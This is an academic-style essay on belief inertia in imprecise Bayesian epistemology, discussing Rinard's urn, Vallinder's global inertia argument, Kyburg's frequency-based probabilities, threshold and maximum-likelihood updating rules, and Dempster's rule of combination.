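Rinard proposes using intervals to say less about a belief. On the usual reading, giving Candace a spread of [0.00001, 0.99999] means that no number outside the interval is her credence, and that for every number inside it, there is no fact about whether that number is her credence. Rinard keeps only the first part. The interval then gives limits within which Candace's belief surely lies, and leaves open what is true inside them. On this reading, [0.000011, 0.99998] describes the same belief just as accurately and is slightly more informative. Any such description can be improved again, so there is no best one. Rinard conjectures that no formal description of a belief could be both completely accurate and as specific as possible.

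This explains how someone can learn about the urn that is either all green or one tenth green. If a person's credence in the all-green hypothesis surely lies above 0.00001 before the first draw, it surely lies above 0.99999 after ten green marbles, so we don't need to know her exact starting credence.

The limits-only reading also allows her belief to change a great deal while [0, 1] stays the same. The interval excludes nothing, so it accurately describes anyone's belief, including hers before and after the draws. Its failure to narrow shows only that it was an uninformative description.

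But the new reading allows learning only if the person had narrower limits to begin with, because otherwise we'd have nothing to calculate with. Those limits come from Rinard's claim that a person with no evidence surely isn't close to certainty either way.

For the mystery coin, that claim needs to cover more than the next toss. By Vallinder's theorem, every member of a person's credal set can give heads a credence between 0.00001 and 0.99999, and the person can still learn nothing. But Rinard's reasoning extends naturally to the coin's chance of heads. We can divide the possible chances into a hundred bands, each 0.01 wide. Someone with no evidence that the chance lies outside a particular band shouldn't be almost certain that it does, so we can require every member of the set to give each band a credence of at least one in a million.

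This requirement is very weak, since it still allows starting credences in heads from about 0.00005 to 0.99995. Yet after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, every member that meets it has a credence in heads between 0.4 and 0.6. The requirement excludes the members with enormous prior weights, because they assign almost no probability to the bands far from their starting credence.

More tosses would narrow the spread only to a hundredth or two, because the requirement doesn't say how a member should divide its credence within a band. Narrower bands would allow more precise learning, but they would need lower minimums, because ten million bands can't each have a credence of one in a million. Any choice of how quickly the minimum should fall as the bands narrow would be as hard to justify as a cap on the prior weight.

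### Does it matter when a possibility occurs to you?

Inertia may also make it matter whether a possibility occurs to someone before or after the evidence arrives, which Xu finds hard to accept.

Rinard's urn can illustrate how two people with the same information might end up with different credences. Before the first draw, Ann learns that the urn's marbles are either all green or one tenth green. She has no evidence about which, so she adopts a maximally imprecise credence, and seeing ten green marbles drawn doesn't change it. Ben watches the same ten draws without wondering what is in the urn, and only afterwards learns of the two possibilities. He already has strong evidence when he first considers them, so a rule that prescribes maximal imprecision for people with *no* evidence doesn't apply to him. He may well become almost sure that the urn is all green, while Ann still has no opinion.

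Philosophers don't seem to have replied to Xu in print yet. A defender of inertia could say that Ben should work out what he would have believed if he had thought of the two possibilities at the start, and then update on the ten marbles. That would give him the full spread of credences too. It would no longer matter whether he thought of the possibilities before or after seeing the marbles, but inertia would then affect someone who had strong evidence before he had any view on the question.

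Precise credences can also lead to order effects. Pettigrew explains in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* that epistemologists have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory account of how to respond to new possibilities. Suppose someone has credence 1/2 in each of Rinard's two hypotheses, and it then occurs to her that the urn might be half green. If she gives this third possibility 1/3 and divides the rest equally before seeing three green marbles, her credence in it falls to about 0.11. If she sees the marbles first and then gives it 1/3, it stays at 1/3. She can avoid the conflict in the same way as Ben, by asking what she would have thought earlier. She then gets 0.11 in either order, which is a sensible answer, whereas Ben gets the full spread.

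Inertia doesn't always make the order matter. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed reverse Bayesianism, a rule that a new possibility shouldn't change the ratios between a person's credences in the old ones. Suppose she follows this rule and gives the half-green urn the full spread (0, 1) whenever it occurs to her. After three green marbles, every member of her set has odds of 1,000 to 1 for the all-green urn over the one-tenth-green urn, and the half-green urn has the full spread, whether she thought of it before or after the draws. The order makes no difference here because the new possibility is inert. Xu's order effect arises only if a person lets old evidence shape her view of a new possibility but would have ignored the same evidence had it come later.

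## Can someone who believes only what the evidence supports avoid inertia?

Ann would have learned from the ten green marbles if her credence in the all-green urn had started no lower than one in a million. But she had no evidence for that limit or any other. Most repairs to inertia have the same problem, because they exclude probability functions from the representor. According to evidentialism, the view that evidence alone should determine what people believe, only evidence could justify excluding them.

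Evidentialism also led many people to adopt imprecise credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example of Elga's in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact number for how confident you should be that the next object will be more toothpaste looks made up.

Peden lists four things that evidentialists usually want. The strength of a belief should be proportional to the evidence (Proportionality). Two people with the same evidence should have the same belief (Uniqueness). If two bodies of evidence differ in the support they give, beliefs should reflect the difference (Representation). Only evidence, and not moral considerations or wishful thinking, should affect what a person believes (Exclusion).

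Precise priors can make someone confident of things they have no evidence for. Suppose someone knows nothing about a strange coin, has credence 0.5 in heads on each toss, and would raise it to 0.51 for the second toss after a head on the first. Their credence in two heads is 0.5 × 0.51, or 0.255. So they are fairly confident that the coin won't land heads twice, even though they have no evidence against two heads.

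### Which functions does the evidence allow?

Vallinder states the evidentialist's rule for representors as the evidence grounding thesis, which is that a rational person's representor contains all and only the functions compatible with her total evidence. The word "all" matters most, because it means she can't exclude a compatible function just because she finds it silly.

The rule needs an account of compatibility. White's chance grounding thesis, the rule about chances that Rinard rejected in Candace's case, offers one. Under this thesis, a person may have a precise credence only on the basis of known chances. Otherwise, her spread should cover every chance that her evidence leaves open.

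Joyce's counterexample is an urn full of biased coins. For every coin with chance x of heads, the urn holds another with chance 1 − x. Someone picks a coin at random and is about to toss it. Its chance of heads could be anything for all you know, so under White's thesis your credence in heads should spread over the full range of chances. But your credence should be exactly 0.5, because each member of your representor has to give any range of chances the same credence as its mirror image around 0.5, which makes the average chance of heads 0.5 for each member.

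A referee suggested to Vallinder that this might hold only until someone picks the coin. Before then, heads arguably has a known chance of 0.5, so the example would not count against White. Vallinder sides with Joyce and revises the thesis. On his version, a function belongs to the representor if and only if it comes from a density over the possible chances and that density meets every constraint the evidence imposes. For example, if you know that the biases are symmetrical, every density must be symmetrical too.

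The symmetrical urn gives you a precise credence at first, but you lose it once the tossing starts. Suppose the coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000. One symmetrical density is concentrated almost entirely very close to 0.5, and it stays there. Another is split equally between chances close to 0.99 and chances close to 0.01. The tosses are about 10⁷⁹⁸ times as probable if the chance of heads is 0.99 as they are if it is 0.01, so the credence in heads given by this second density rises to about 0.99. Your spread now runs from 0.5 to almost 1, and more tosses with the same frequency won't narrow it.

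Some credences seem unreasonable for reasons that have nothing to do with chances. Vallinder's friend Jakob loves spicy food, and the two of them have eaten phaal, an extremely hot curry, a few times in the past year. A credence of 0.001 that Jakob will eat phaal tonight seems too low, and 0.9 seems too high, though it's hard to name a known chance that excludes either number. So the revised thesis may be incomplete. A defender could deny that these credences are unreasonable, but then more functions would belong in the representor, which would make inertia worse.

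### From one coin to nearly everything

Vallinder argues that under the evidence grounding thesis, cases of inertia are everywhere, which would make inertia harder to accept than if it arose only in rare cases like the mystery coin.

His argument begins with the prior representor, the one a person would have with no evidence. Nobody has ever been in that position, but it still makes sense to apply a rule about evidence to the prior, because it also records how a person weighs evidence. Her beliefs at any time are her prior conditionalized on everything she has learned. If she should have a wide spread for black after hearing about the urn of unknown colours, then her prior must already contain functions that disagree about black *given* that description. Joyce's judgements about urns therefore imply something about priors.

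Next, Vallinder asks which functions are compatible with no evidence. The Principal Principle rules some out, because it requires a credence of x in a proposition P given that P's chance is x. Physical symmetry may do the same. Given that a coin is evenly weighted and that someone tosses it in a suitable way, perhaps every function should say that its chance of heads is 0.5. People may also have to defer to experts, given that they are experts. All these principles restrict only conditional credences. If f is a function's density over the possible chances of P, its unconditional credence in P is

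c(P) = ∫ x f(x) dx

An agent with no evidence about the chance can't rule out any f, so c(P) can be anything between 0 and 1. Some people accept the regularity principle, which forbids credences of 0 and 1 in contingent propositions (those that could be true or false), but this removes only the endpoints. So every contingent proposition starts out with a maximally imprecise credence.

As with the coin, she could narrow one of these spreads by learning P or its chance, but she can't learn the chance by counting outcomes.

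Physical symmetry doesn't give her a way to work out the chance. Jakob's dinner has no relevant symmetries, and even for a coin she'd have to know that its size and the time of day make no difference. The rest of us know this from experience and physics, but a physical theory is contingent, so she starts with a full spread for it. She can never conditionalize on the theory itself, because it goes beyond any evidence she could collect.

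Deferring to experts doesn't help much either. An expert who became confident of P by ordinary inductive reasoning has gone beyond her evidence by the standards of the thesis, and so has anyone who defers to her. The agent can therefore defer only to experts who have learned P outright or who rely on someone who has. But the claim that someone is an expert is also contingent, so the agent's credence in it is maximally imprecise too.

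The imprecise Dirichlet model shows that an agent can start with a full spread of credences and still learn. She can't learn if she must keep *every* credence function the evidence allows. Suppose she has seen a coin land heads 1,000 times. There could be a device that makes the coin land heads exactly 1,000 times and then tails. A credence function that assigns 1 to this device obeys the Principal Principle, fits the evidence perfectly and gives heads on the next toss a credence of 0. For any r between 0 and 1, there could also be a device that makes the coin land heads 1,000 times and then gives it a chance r of heads. With no evidence against these devices, she must keep a function for each of them. If regularity forbids certainty, the same argument works with functions that assign each device a credence close to 1.

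Vallinder calls the result global belief inertia. A rational person has a maximally imprecise credence in every proposition unless her evidence entails it or its negation. After she has seen a million black ravens, her credence that the next one will be black is still maximally imprecise, as it was before she saw the first. Joyce's tolerance for inertia is harder to share when inertia affects every proposition her evidence doesn't settle than when it affects one peculiar coin.

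### Learning without going beyond the evidence

An evidentialist who keeps every credence function compatible with her evidence can't learn. To learn, she has to add a restriction that her evidence doesn't support, which is what Joyce criticised in the principle of indifference. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues more generally that the imprecise view faces the same worries about arbitrariness that were supposed to motivate it.

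Peden applies this to starting with a spread of [δ, 1 − δ] for some tiny δ. The evidence doesn't settle whether δ should be one in a million or one in a billion, which is a problem for Uniqueness. He adds that with the narrower spread, a person would have to give a very low credence to a long run of heads, although she has no evidence against one. This second objection holds if the tosses are independent according to every member, but it doesn't hold in general. A member could assign credence 1 − δ to the coin always landing heads, and it would then assign at least that credence to a run of any length.

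Precise Bayesians have a related problem. They also want to call a prior unreasonable if a million tosses barely move it, but Vallinder can't find a principle that would justify this. The Principal Principle is too weak to exclude such priors, and the principle of indifference is so strong that it excludes nearly all priors. Still, a precise evidentialist is at worst permitted to adopt a stubborn prior, while an imprecise evidentialist who accepts the evidence grounding thesis is required to include every stubborn prior.

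### Castro and Hart's dilemma

Castro and Hart (2019), in *The imprecise impermissivist's dilemma*, approach the problem through a debate about disagreement. Impermissivists hold that a body of evidence permits at most one attitude towards a proposition. Permissivists reply with cases in which several attitudes look reasonable. Some impermissivists answer that the one rational attitude in such cases is a broad one that includes all the others. On this view, if every credence from 0.2 to 0.6 looks reasonable, everyone should have the spread [0.2, 0.6]. Castro and Hart argue that this answer leads to an indefensible epistemology.

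As Bradley presents their argument, someone who believes only what the evidence supports should agree that credences mustn't be arbitrary, so her belief state should include every precise credence function that fits her evidence and the principles of rationality. For the mystery coin, that seems to mean every beta prior, however large its prior weight, and someone who starts with all of them can't learn the chance of heads.

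One of Bradley's two replies is that the Dirichlet model refutes the claim that credences that span (0, 1) before the evidence must still span (0, 1) after it. This reply doesn't help anyone who must include every beta prior.

His second reply is that rationality also requires the cap on prior weight, which is set by a person's attitude to risk. He argues that the cap isn't arbitrary, because it reflects something real about the person.

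An evidentialist can't accept this as it stands. Suppose two people watch the same coin land heads seven times in ten. The bolder one caps the prior weight at 2, so her credences in heads range from 0.583 to 0.75. The more cautious one caps it at 20, so hers range from about 0.23 to 0.9. Only the first is determinately more confident of heads than of tails. They have the same evidence but different credences, which violates Uniqueness. The difference comes from their appetite for risk, which isn't evidence, so it also violates Exclusion.

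Bradley doesn't seem to mind. He distinguishes the claim that each person has exactly one rational attitude from the claim that this attitude must be the same for everyone. If the rational attitude depends partly on a person's attitude to risk, the first claim can be true without the second, and he thinks that imposing one level of caution on everybody would be "too much impermissivism". That position is reasonable, but a precise Bayesian can also take it by using her attitude to risk to choose one of Carnap's methods, as Bradley points out. If sets of priors have an advantage here, it comes from how they handle different descriptions of the possibilities, as in the box factory example, and not from evidentialism.

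He has a fallback argument in case Castro and Hart insist that every attitude to risk is arbitrary. A person with all the beta priors has some informative credences about the number of heads in further tosses. For instance, her credence in exactly five heads in the next ten can't be above 0.246, the value for a fair coin. But that limit is the same after a million tosses as at the start, so it doesn't help her learn.

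### What would it cost to give up the thesis?

Joyce's wording might allow a person to avoid inertia, because he says that her representor contains the functions she *takes* to be compatible with her evidence. If compatibility is up to her, she can leave out functions with enormous prior weights because she finds them unreasonable, and she'll learn. But another person might take only one function to be compatible with the same evidence. That person would have precise credences and still obey the rule, so Joyce could no longer call her irrational.

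Vallinder tentatively favours a more open concession, dropping the word "all". The representor must still contain only compatible functions, but it needn't contain every one. Imprecise credences about the urns then become permissible instead of compulsory, and how far to go beyond thin evidence becomes a matter of taste. This weakens the complaint against precise Bayesians. They go far beyond the evidence when they could stay closer to it, but everyone who learns anything goes beyond it to some extent.

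A rule that kept the flexibility but forbade exact numbers would also have to forbid spreads that are too narrow. It seems clear that today's evidence supports no precise credence that four millimetres of rain will fall on Paris on 3 April 2237, and a spread from 0.0300 to 0.0301 looks no better. As Vallinder says, forbidding credences that are too precise requires a more detailed account of how evidence supports spreads.

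A third option is to hold that some prior representors are rational and others aren't, and that this is an a priori fact that doesn't rest on evidence. Most precise Bayesians already believe this about single priors. They think that a prior that a million tosses wouldn't change is irrational, and that its irrationality can't depend on evidence, because a prior comes before any evidence. Vallinder thinks that people who share Joyce's motives won't be happy with this option, since Joyce attacked precise Bayesians who claimed to know the one right prior.

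This option suits evidentialism better than he allows. If a prior records how a person weighs evidence, then leaving out the stubborn functions is part of her view about what a run of tosses supports, and she doesn't need separate evidence for it. Every evidentialist needs some view of this kind. Peden's definition requires evidence to determine belief "purely and properly", and "properly" implies a standard for weighing evidence. But a precise Bayesian can use the same defence and say that 0.5 is the proper response to the black-and-white urn. Joyce's complaint that she acts as if she had evidence she lacks is then not enough to refute her. He would need a new argument that the right standards for weighing evidence don't determine a single number. He would also have to show, as Vallinder asks, that none of the representors he calls rational leads to widespread inertia.

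### Taking probabilities from frequencies

Peden thinks an evidentialist can keep imprecise probabilities and avoid inertia if she gives up prior representors. He defends the philosopher Henry Kyburg's system, in which a probability measures how strongly evidence supports a conclusion and is derived from known frequencies. If all you know is that a bird is a swan and that between 90% and 95% of swans are white, the probability that it is white is [0.9, 0.95]. In this system, your degree of belief should match the interval, which isn't a summary of a set of probability functions.

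A thing usually belongs to many classes with different frequencies, which are called reference classes, so Kyburg needs rules for choosing among them. Three do most of the work:

- **Specificity:** if two intervals conflict, use the narrower class. If the swan is Australian, and only 1% to 5% of Australian swans are white, you should ignore the figure for swans in general. Intervals conflict when neither lies inside the other.
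- **Richness:** if two intervals conflict, use the one that takes in more of your statistical information. Suppose one pile of 52 cards has 13 red cards and another has 39. Half the cards are red, but if you know that you'll draw from the second pile only when two fair coins both land heads, the right figure for red is 0.375.
- **Precision:** among the intervals that survive, prefer the more informative. If between 5% and 99% of today's tosses of a pound coin landed heads, and between 49% and 51% of tosses of pound coins in general do, use the second.

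On Kyburg's account, if we have no relevant statistics about the next toss of a mystery coin, the probability of heads is [0, 1], because we know only that the frequency of heads in the class containing just that toss is either 0 or 1. So Kyburg starts from the same ignorance as the imprecise Bayesian.

Now suppose the coin lands heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. Whatever the long-run frequency of heads is, in about 95% or more of all possible runs of 1,000 tosses, the proportion of heads is within 0.031 of it. You have no information that your run is unusual, so the probability that its proportion is this close is at least about 0.95. Kyburg lets you *accept* a statement and add it to your evidence once its probability passes some level, written α. If 0.95 is enough, you accept that the long-run frequency lies between 0.469 and 0.531.

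You now have two intervals for the next toss, [0, 1] and [0.469, 0.531]. The first comes from the narrower class, but Specificity applies only when intervals conflict, and these don't because the second lies inside the first. Precision therefore applies, and the probability of heads is [0.469, 0.531].

| Level needed for acceptance | After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses | After 500,000 heads in 1 million |
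|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.469 to 0.531 | 0.499 to 0.501 |
| 99% | 0.459 to 0.541 | 0.499 to 0.501 |
| 99.9999% | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.498 to 0.502 |

Conditionalizing on the result made the person with the full spread of credences lose her confidence that the frequency would match the chance. In Kyburg's system she would keep that confidence unless she had evidence that her sample was atypical.

Peden shows that this works under quite general conditions. The person must be able to infer a frequency statement narrower than [0, 1] about a class that includes the next case, and she must have no background information that undermines it. She doesn't have to assume random sampling. Suppose you are about to draw a card from a Tarot deck, and a reliable friend tells you that 90% of the cards are Fools. The probability of drawing a Fool goes from [0, 1] to exactly 0.9, even if you don't know how the card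 is drawn. If you later learn that the procedure is biased against Fools, that information overrides the 90% figure. The probability of a hypothesis stays at [0, 1] if the person has no relevant statistics for it.

Matching credences to frequencies could bring back the principle of indifference. Suppose every colour falls under one of eleven terms. Then, for a marble from the urn of unknown colours, exactly one of the eleven statements "the marble is black", "the marble is white" and so on is true. The frequency of truth among them is therefore 1/11, and White proved that a simple rule for matching credences to frequencies leads to indifference. Kyburg blocks the argument by not letting words like "true" define a reference class. Peden admits that this restriction rests on a prior opposition to indifference.

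A bigger question is whether acceptance is any more evidentialist than a cap on prior weight. The person adds a statement to her evidence that her observations don't entail. Peden says that the level α might be fixed or might depend on the context. If it depends on how much risk a person wants to take, two people who have seen the same tosses can end up with different intervals, as they could with Bradley's cap. Peden acknowledges that evidentialism loses much of its purpose if subjective choices help to determine what counts as evidence. If instead everyone must use the same α, that value needs a defence, much as δ did. At α = 1, only statements that the observations entail would be accepted, and inertia would return. Peden replies that any plausible theory has to allow some inference beyond what the evidence entails, but he doesn't claim to have justified Kyburg's way of doing it.

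Kyburg's probabilities also don't always change by conditionalization, and there may be no single probability function whose conditional probabilities stay inside all of his intervals. That makes them hard to use for planning bets that depend on what you learn later. Peden adds that philosophers have good though inconclusive arguments for conditionalization, including arguments that it makes beliefs more accurate. He says these arguments would undermine Kyburg's method if someone extended them to imprecise beliefs.

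Peden advises even convinced followers of Kyburg not to abandon imprecise Bayesianism, partly for practical reasons. In Kyburg's system, you have to go back over everything you know to find the right reference class each time you get new evidence, whereas an imprecise Bayesian can work out her new spread from conditional probabilities she already has. When statistics are plentiful, as they usually are in science, Richness dominates and the two methods often agree. Peden therefore suggests using imprecise Bayesian updating as a simplified model, much as physicists use idealised ones. It would be a poor model of someone who starts with no statistics, because it would leave her stuck at [0, 1].

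## Would a different updating rule restore learning?

Kyburg avoids belief inertia by giving up sets of probability functions. Someone who wants to keep the set can instead change the rule for updating it. In Rinard's urn, the members that hold the spread in place are also the ones that predicted the green marbles worst. A member with credence r in the all-green hypothesis, H1, gives a run of k green marbles a probability of

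r + (1 − r)/10ᵏ

A member gives ten green marbles a probability of about 0.5 if its r is 0.5, but only about two in ten billion if its r is one in ten billion. The standard rule conditionalizes both members and keeps both with equal standing, because it drops a member only for giving the evidence a probability of exactly 0. Several writers have suggested also dropping members that predicted the evidence very badly.

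### Keeping only the best predictors

Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the members of the credal set that gave the evidence the highest probability, then conditionalizes them. Vallinder attributes the rule to the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who published it in 1993.

In Rinard's urn, the rule produces certainty far too fast. Suppose a person starts with the spread [0, 1] for H1 and sees one green marble. The member that assigned H1 probability 1 also assigned the green marble probability 1, and every other member assigned it less. The rule therefore drops all the others, and a single marble makes her certain that the urn is all green, although the other kind of urn would produce a green marble one time in ten. If the next marble is white, the only remaining member assigned it probability 0, so she cannot conditionalize on it.

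With the open interval (0, 1), the rule fails at the first marble because it leaves an empty set. For every member, another with a slightly higher credence in H1 predicted the marble slightly better, so no member is best.

The rule also keeps a member that nobody had a reason to prefer. If the person starts with [0.01, 0.99], it keeps only the member at 0.99, the highest starting credence in H1. Levi warned against reading a representor as a list of candidates for one true credence, which is how maximum-likelihood updating treats it.

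### Dropping members below a threshold

A gentler rule drops only the members that assigned the evidence a low probability. Vallinder discusses a version that Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele mentioned in 2014, which keeps a member only if that probability is above some fixed number t. He points out that this can leave the set empty. Any particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹ even for someone who knows that the coin is fair, so after enough tosses the probability that each member assigns to the sequence would fall below t.

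Comparing the members avoids this. Suppose the person keeps only the members whose probability for the evidence is at least one tenth of the highest (or of the limit that the members approach, if none is highest). She starts with (0, 1) for H1 in Rinard's urn and learns that four draws all came up green. The members' probabilities for that evidence approach 1, so she keeps those that gave it at least 0.1. Among these, the lowest starting credence in H1 is just under 0.1. Conditionalizing raises it to about 0.999, and the other remaining members end up higher.

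But if she updates after each marble instead of on all four together, she learns nothing. Even a member that is almost sure the urn is one tenth green gives the next marble at least a 0.1 probability of being green, so every member passes the test. The survivors' probabilities fill (0, 1) again, and the same thing happens at the next draw.

Vallinder notes that the order of the evidence also matters. Suppose she learns that two draws were green, which is a hundred times as probable if H1 is true as if it is false. She also hears a report from someone who has peeked into the urn, and this report is a hundred times as probable if H1 is false. If she learns about the marbles first, she drops every member below 1/11, and the rest move up to between 10/11 and 1. The report then drops no members, and her final spread runs from 1/11 to 1. If she hears the report first, her final spread runs from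 0 to 10/11. Although the two pieces of evidence cancel out exactly, she leans towards whichever came first.

### Judging members on everything they predicted

The order stops mattering if the person always goes back to her original set and checks how well each member predicted the whole record so far. Epstein and Schneider (2007) model learners of this kind in *Learning Under Ambiguity*. Heyen (2014) describes their model as rejecting starting priors that become implausible during learning. According to *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity*, agents in this model eventually learn the truth about a single urn.

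Here is the lowest credence in H1 after different numbers of green marbles, for someone who starts with [0, 1] and judges each member of the credal set on all the evidence so far.

| Share of the highest probability needed to survive | 1 green marble | 2 green marbles | 4 green marbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the standard rule) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.909 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.889 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
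| 1 (maximum likelihood) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The result no longer depends on whether she looks at the marbles one at a time, or on whether the contrary report comes before or after the two green marbles. Together, the marbles and the report are equally probable on both hypotheses, so every member passes and she has the full spread.

Dropped members can therefore come back. After the two marbles alone, her spread at a threshold of 0.1 ran from 0.909 to 1, and the report restored the members below 0.909. Her current spread doesn't show which members might return, so she has to remember the original set and the record.

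The whole-record rule also solves the problem of the mystery coin, which limits on starting credences couldn't solve. With the near-ignorance prior for that coin and a threshold of 0.1, the spread for heads on the next toss is about 0.466 to 0.534 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, close to what Kyburg's system gives at the 95% level. After a million tosses with the same frequency, the spread is about 0.499 to 0.501. The rule discards the stubborn prior Beta(9400, 600), which stayed at 0.9 after the thousand tosses, because it gave that sequence a probability more than 10²⁶⁰ times lower than a fair coin does. The person needs no cap on prior weight or limit on starting credences, because the tosses rule out the priors that prevented learning.

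A different updating rule can also make small chances of misreading the coin much less harmful. On the standard rule with a prior weight of 2, any chance of misreading, however small, cuts the imprecise Dirichlet model's lower bound after one head from 1/3 to 0. Cattaneo's *Continuous updating rules for imprecise probabilities* traces such jumps to members of the set of priors that the data have "almost contradicted". A tiny change in the model determines whether the standard rule drops or keeps those members. Cattaneo's alternative keeps only the members whose probability for the data exceeds some fraction β of the highest. With β at 0.1, one head raises the lower bound to 0.40 if there is no chance of misreading and to 0.36 if the chance is 1%. *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, also by Cattaneo, argues that the jumps make the usual rules less robust.

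None of this helps someone with the vacuous prior. Some of the functions that keep its spread at [0, 1] were certain of the evidence in advance, so they survive even maximum-likelihood updating. So do the functions in Vallinder's argument for global inertia that were certain of a special device. Bradley has argued that no belief state that is coherent in Walley's sense can treat all possibilities alike and still be sure to become informative. Dropping functions that predict poorly doesn't avoid this problem, because complete ignorance includes functions that have predicted perfectly so far but differ on everything that comes next.

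### What does a threshold cost?

Vallinder's main objection is that discarding members goes beyond the evidence. Members with a low starting credence in H1 predict four green marbles poorly, but the draws don't contradict any starting credence above 0. A supporter of thresholds can say that the evidence at least determines which members are discarded, whereas a cap on prior weight excludes them before any evidence arrives. That is an advantage, but the evidence doesn't determine the threshold. After two green marbles, a threshold of 0.1 makes the person confident of H1, while a threshold of 0.01 leaves her with no opinion. An evidentialist who objected to δ and to the cap will object to the threshold for the same reason.

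Thresholds can also lead a person to accept bets that are certain to lose her money. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of her sight. If it lands tails, he draws a number from 1 to 100 in a fair lottery. If it lands heads, he picks a number from 1 to 100 by a method she knows nothing about. Her credence in heads is exactly 0.5. He then announces the number 37.

One member of her set assigned probability 1 to his picking 37 after heads, and so assigned the announcement a probability of 0.505. With a threshold of 0.1, every surviving member must have assigned it at least a tenth of that, or 0.0505. Only 0.005 can come from tails and the lottery, so at least 0.0455 must come from heads. Every surviving member's credence in heads is therefore now at least 0.0455/0.0505, or about 0.90.

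The same calculation works for any other number, so she knows in advance that she will become at least 90% confident of heads whatever he announces. Before the announcement, she would pay 45 cents for a ticket that wins a dollar if the coin landed tails. Afterwards, she would pay 85 cents for a ticket that wins a dollar if it landed heads. Exactly one of the tickets will win, so she spends $1.30 to get $1 back. She loses 30 cents however the coin landed, which is called a sure loss. With a lower threshold, the same thing happens in a bigger lottery. For a threshold of 0.01, a thousand numbers are enough.

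The threshold fails here because it favors lucky guesses. For each number, the set contains a member that assigned it certainty, and once the number is announced, the rule compares the other members with that one. Under the standard rule, the announcement would widen her credence in heads from 0.5 to the range from 0 to 0.99. She would be less informed than before, but she wouldn't buy the second ticket.

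*Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong*, another paper by Bradley, proposes a small change to the updating rule that restores inductive learning. The paper acknowledges a similar drawback, which is that beliefs updated this way satisfy only a weaker standard of coherence. How much this matters depends on the proposition. Someone with the full spread for H1 can't suffer a sure loss from bets on H1 alone, because no later credence can be higher than the top of her starting spread. She could suffer one from bets on propositions about which she has more definite opinions, such as whether a fair coin will land heads.

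Heyen found a different oddity in Epstein and Schneider's model. The agents value a bet by its expected payoff on the least favourable member of the set, which is meant to make them cautious. Yet they often prefer a bet on an urn they know little about to the same bet on an urn whose odds they know. Rinard's urn shows how a strict threshold can produce this preference. Suppose a fair coin toss decided the contents of one urn, nobody knows what decided the contents of a second, and a green marble is drawn from each. The credence that the first urn is all green is now 0.909. With a threshold of 0.9, the lowest credence that the second urn is all green is 0.988, so the cautious agent prefers to bet on the second urn. In this example, the oddity disappears at any threshold below 0.55.

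### Dempster's rule

An older alternative, from the statistician Arthur Dempster, belongs to the theory of belief functions, in which a person can support a group of possibilities without dividing the support among them. In *Respecting evidence*, Smith (2022) suggests picturing a rod of mass 1 that you cut into slices and place on sets of possibilities. Your degree of belief in a proposition is the total mass on the sets that entail it.

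A person who knows nothing about Rinard's urn puts all the mass on the set {H1, H2}. Her degree of belief in each hypothesis is then 0, which means that she has no evidence for either, not that she thinks both are false.

Now she sees a green marble. An urn that is one tenth green would also have produced one on a tenth of draws, so a tenth of the mass stays on {H1, H2}. The other nine tenths go to {H1}. A second green marble supports H1 in the same way, and Dempster's rule combines the two by multiplying the masses and placing each product on the overlap of the two sets. The only product that doesn't land on {H1} is 0.1 × 0.1. So 0.01 remains uncommitted, and her belief in H1 is 0.99. After k green marbles it is

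1 − 10⁻ᵏ

If two sets don't overlap, the rule discards the product of their masses and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The evidence from a white marble has all its mass on {H2}, which conflicts with the mass already on {H1}, so her belief in H2 goes to 1. The order of the marbles makes no difference.

*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng 2017) states Dempster's rule for sets of probability functions. The upper bound for H after learning E is the highest probability that any member gives to "H and E", divided by the highest probability that any member gives to E. In the urn, the highest probability for "H2 and k green marbles" is 10⁻ᵏ, and the highest probability for k green marbles is 1. The upper bound for H2 is therefore 10⁻ᵏ, and the lower bound for H1 is 1 − 10⁻ᵏ. The standard rule calculates a ratio for each member and takes the highest, whereas Dempster's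 rule takes the two highest probabilities separately. Here the first comes from a member that gives H2 probability 1, and the second from a member that gives H1 probability 1.

The rule handles the mystery coin too. Suppose each toss draws a random number between 0 and 1 and lands heads if the number is below the coin's chance of heads. After h heads in n tosses, the chance must lie above the h lowest numbers and below the rest. The next random number is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 gaps around the earlier ones. In h of those gaps the coin must land heads, in n − h it must land tails, and in the gap that contains the chance it could land either way. Her belief in heads is therefore h/(n + 1), and 1/(n + 1) is committed to neither heads nor tails. For seven heads in ten tosses, this gives a range from 0.636 to 0.727, the same as the imprecise Dirichlet model with a prior weight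 of 1. Unlike that model, the rule doesn't require her to start with a set of beta priors or choose a prior weight.

### Is evidence vague, or only unspecific?

Smith argues that evidentialists should have wanted belief functions from the start. They usually reason that evidence is sometimes vague, so beliefs should be vague too, and a set of probability functions captures the vagueness. Smith thinks this reasoning assumes that probability functions must be involved somehow. If a reliable source tells a detective that a woman committed the crime, the evidence definitely supports "a woman did it" and gives no support to "Anne did it" or "Betty did it", so it isn't vague. A probability function can't represent this, since it has to divide the support among the women. Smith adds that having no evidence isn't vague either, and compares it to having no money, when it is clear that you can't buy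 anything.

Smith applies this to an example of White's. A test tube contains chemical X or chemical Y, nobody knows how common either is, and a test that is 90% accurate reports X. White says anyone who sees this result should obviously be 90% confident of X, but someone who starts with the full spread of credences still has it afterwards. On Smith's account, the report puts 0.9 of the mass on X and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, so belief in X rises from 0 to 0.9.

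The 90% is not obviously right. If only one tube in a thousand contains X, more than 99% of the reports of X will be wrong, and the person has no idea whether this is such a lab. Smith could answer that a possibility isn't evidence, and that the person should take the frequency into account if she learns it. Dempster's rule lets her do this. Combining the report with a known frequency of one in a thousand gives a belief in X of about 0.0099, close to the 0.0089 that Bayes' rule gives. The results differ slightly because Smith leaves the last tenth of the mass uncommitted, even though a mistaken report of X would mean that the tube contains Y.

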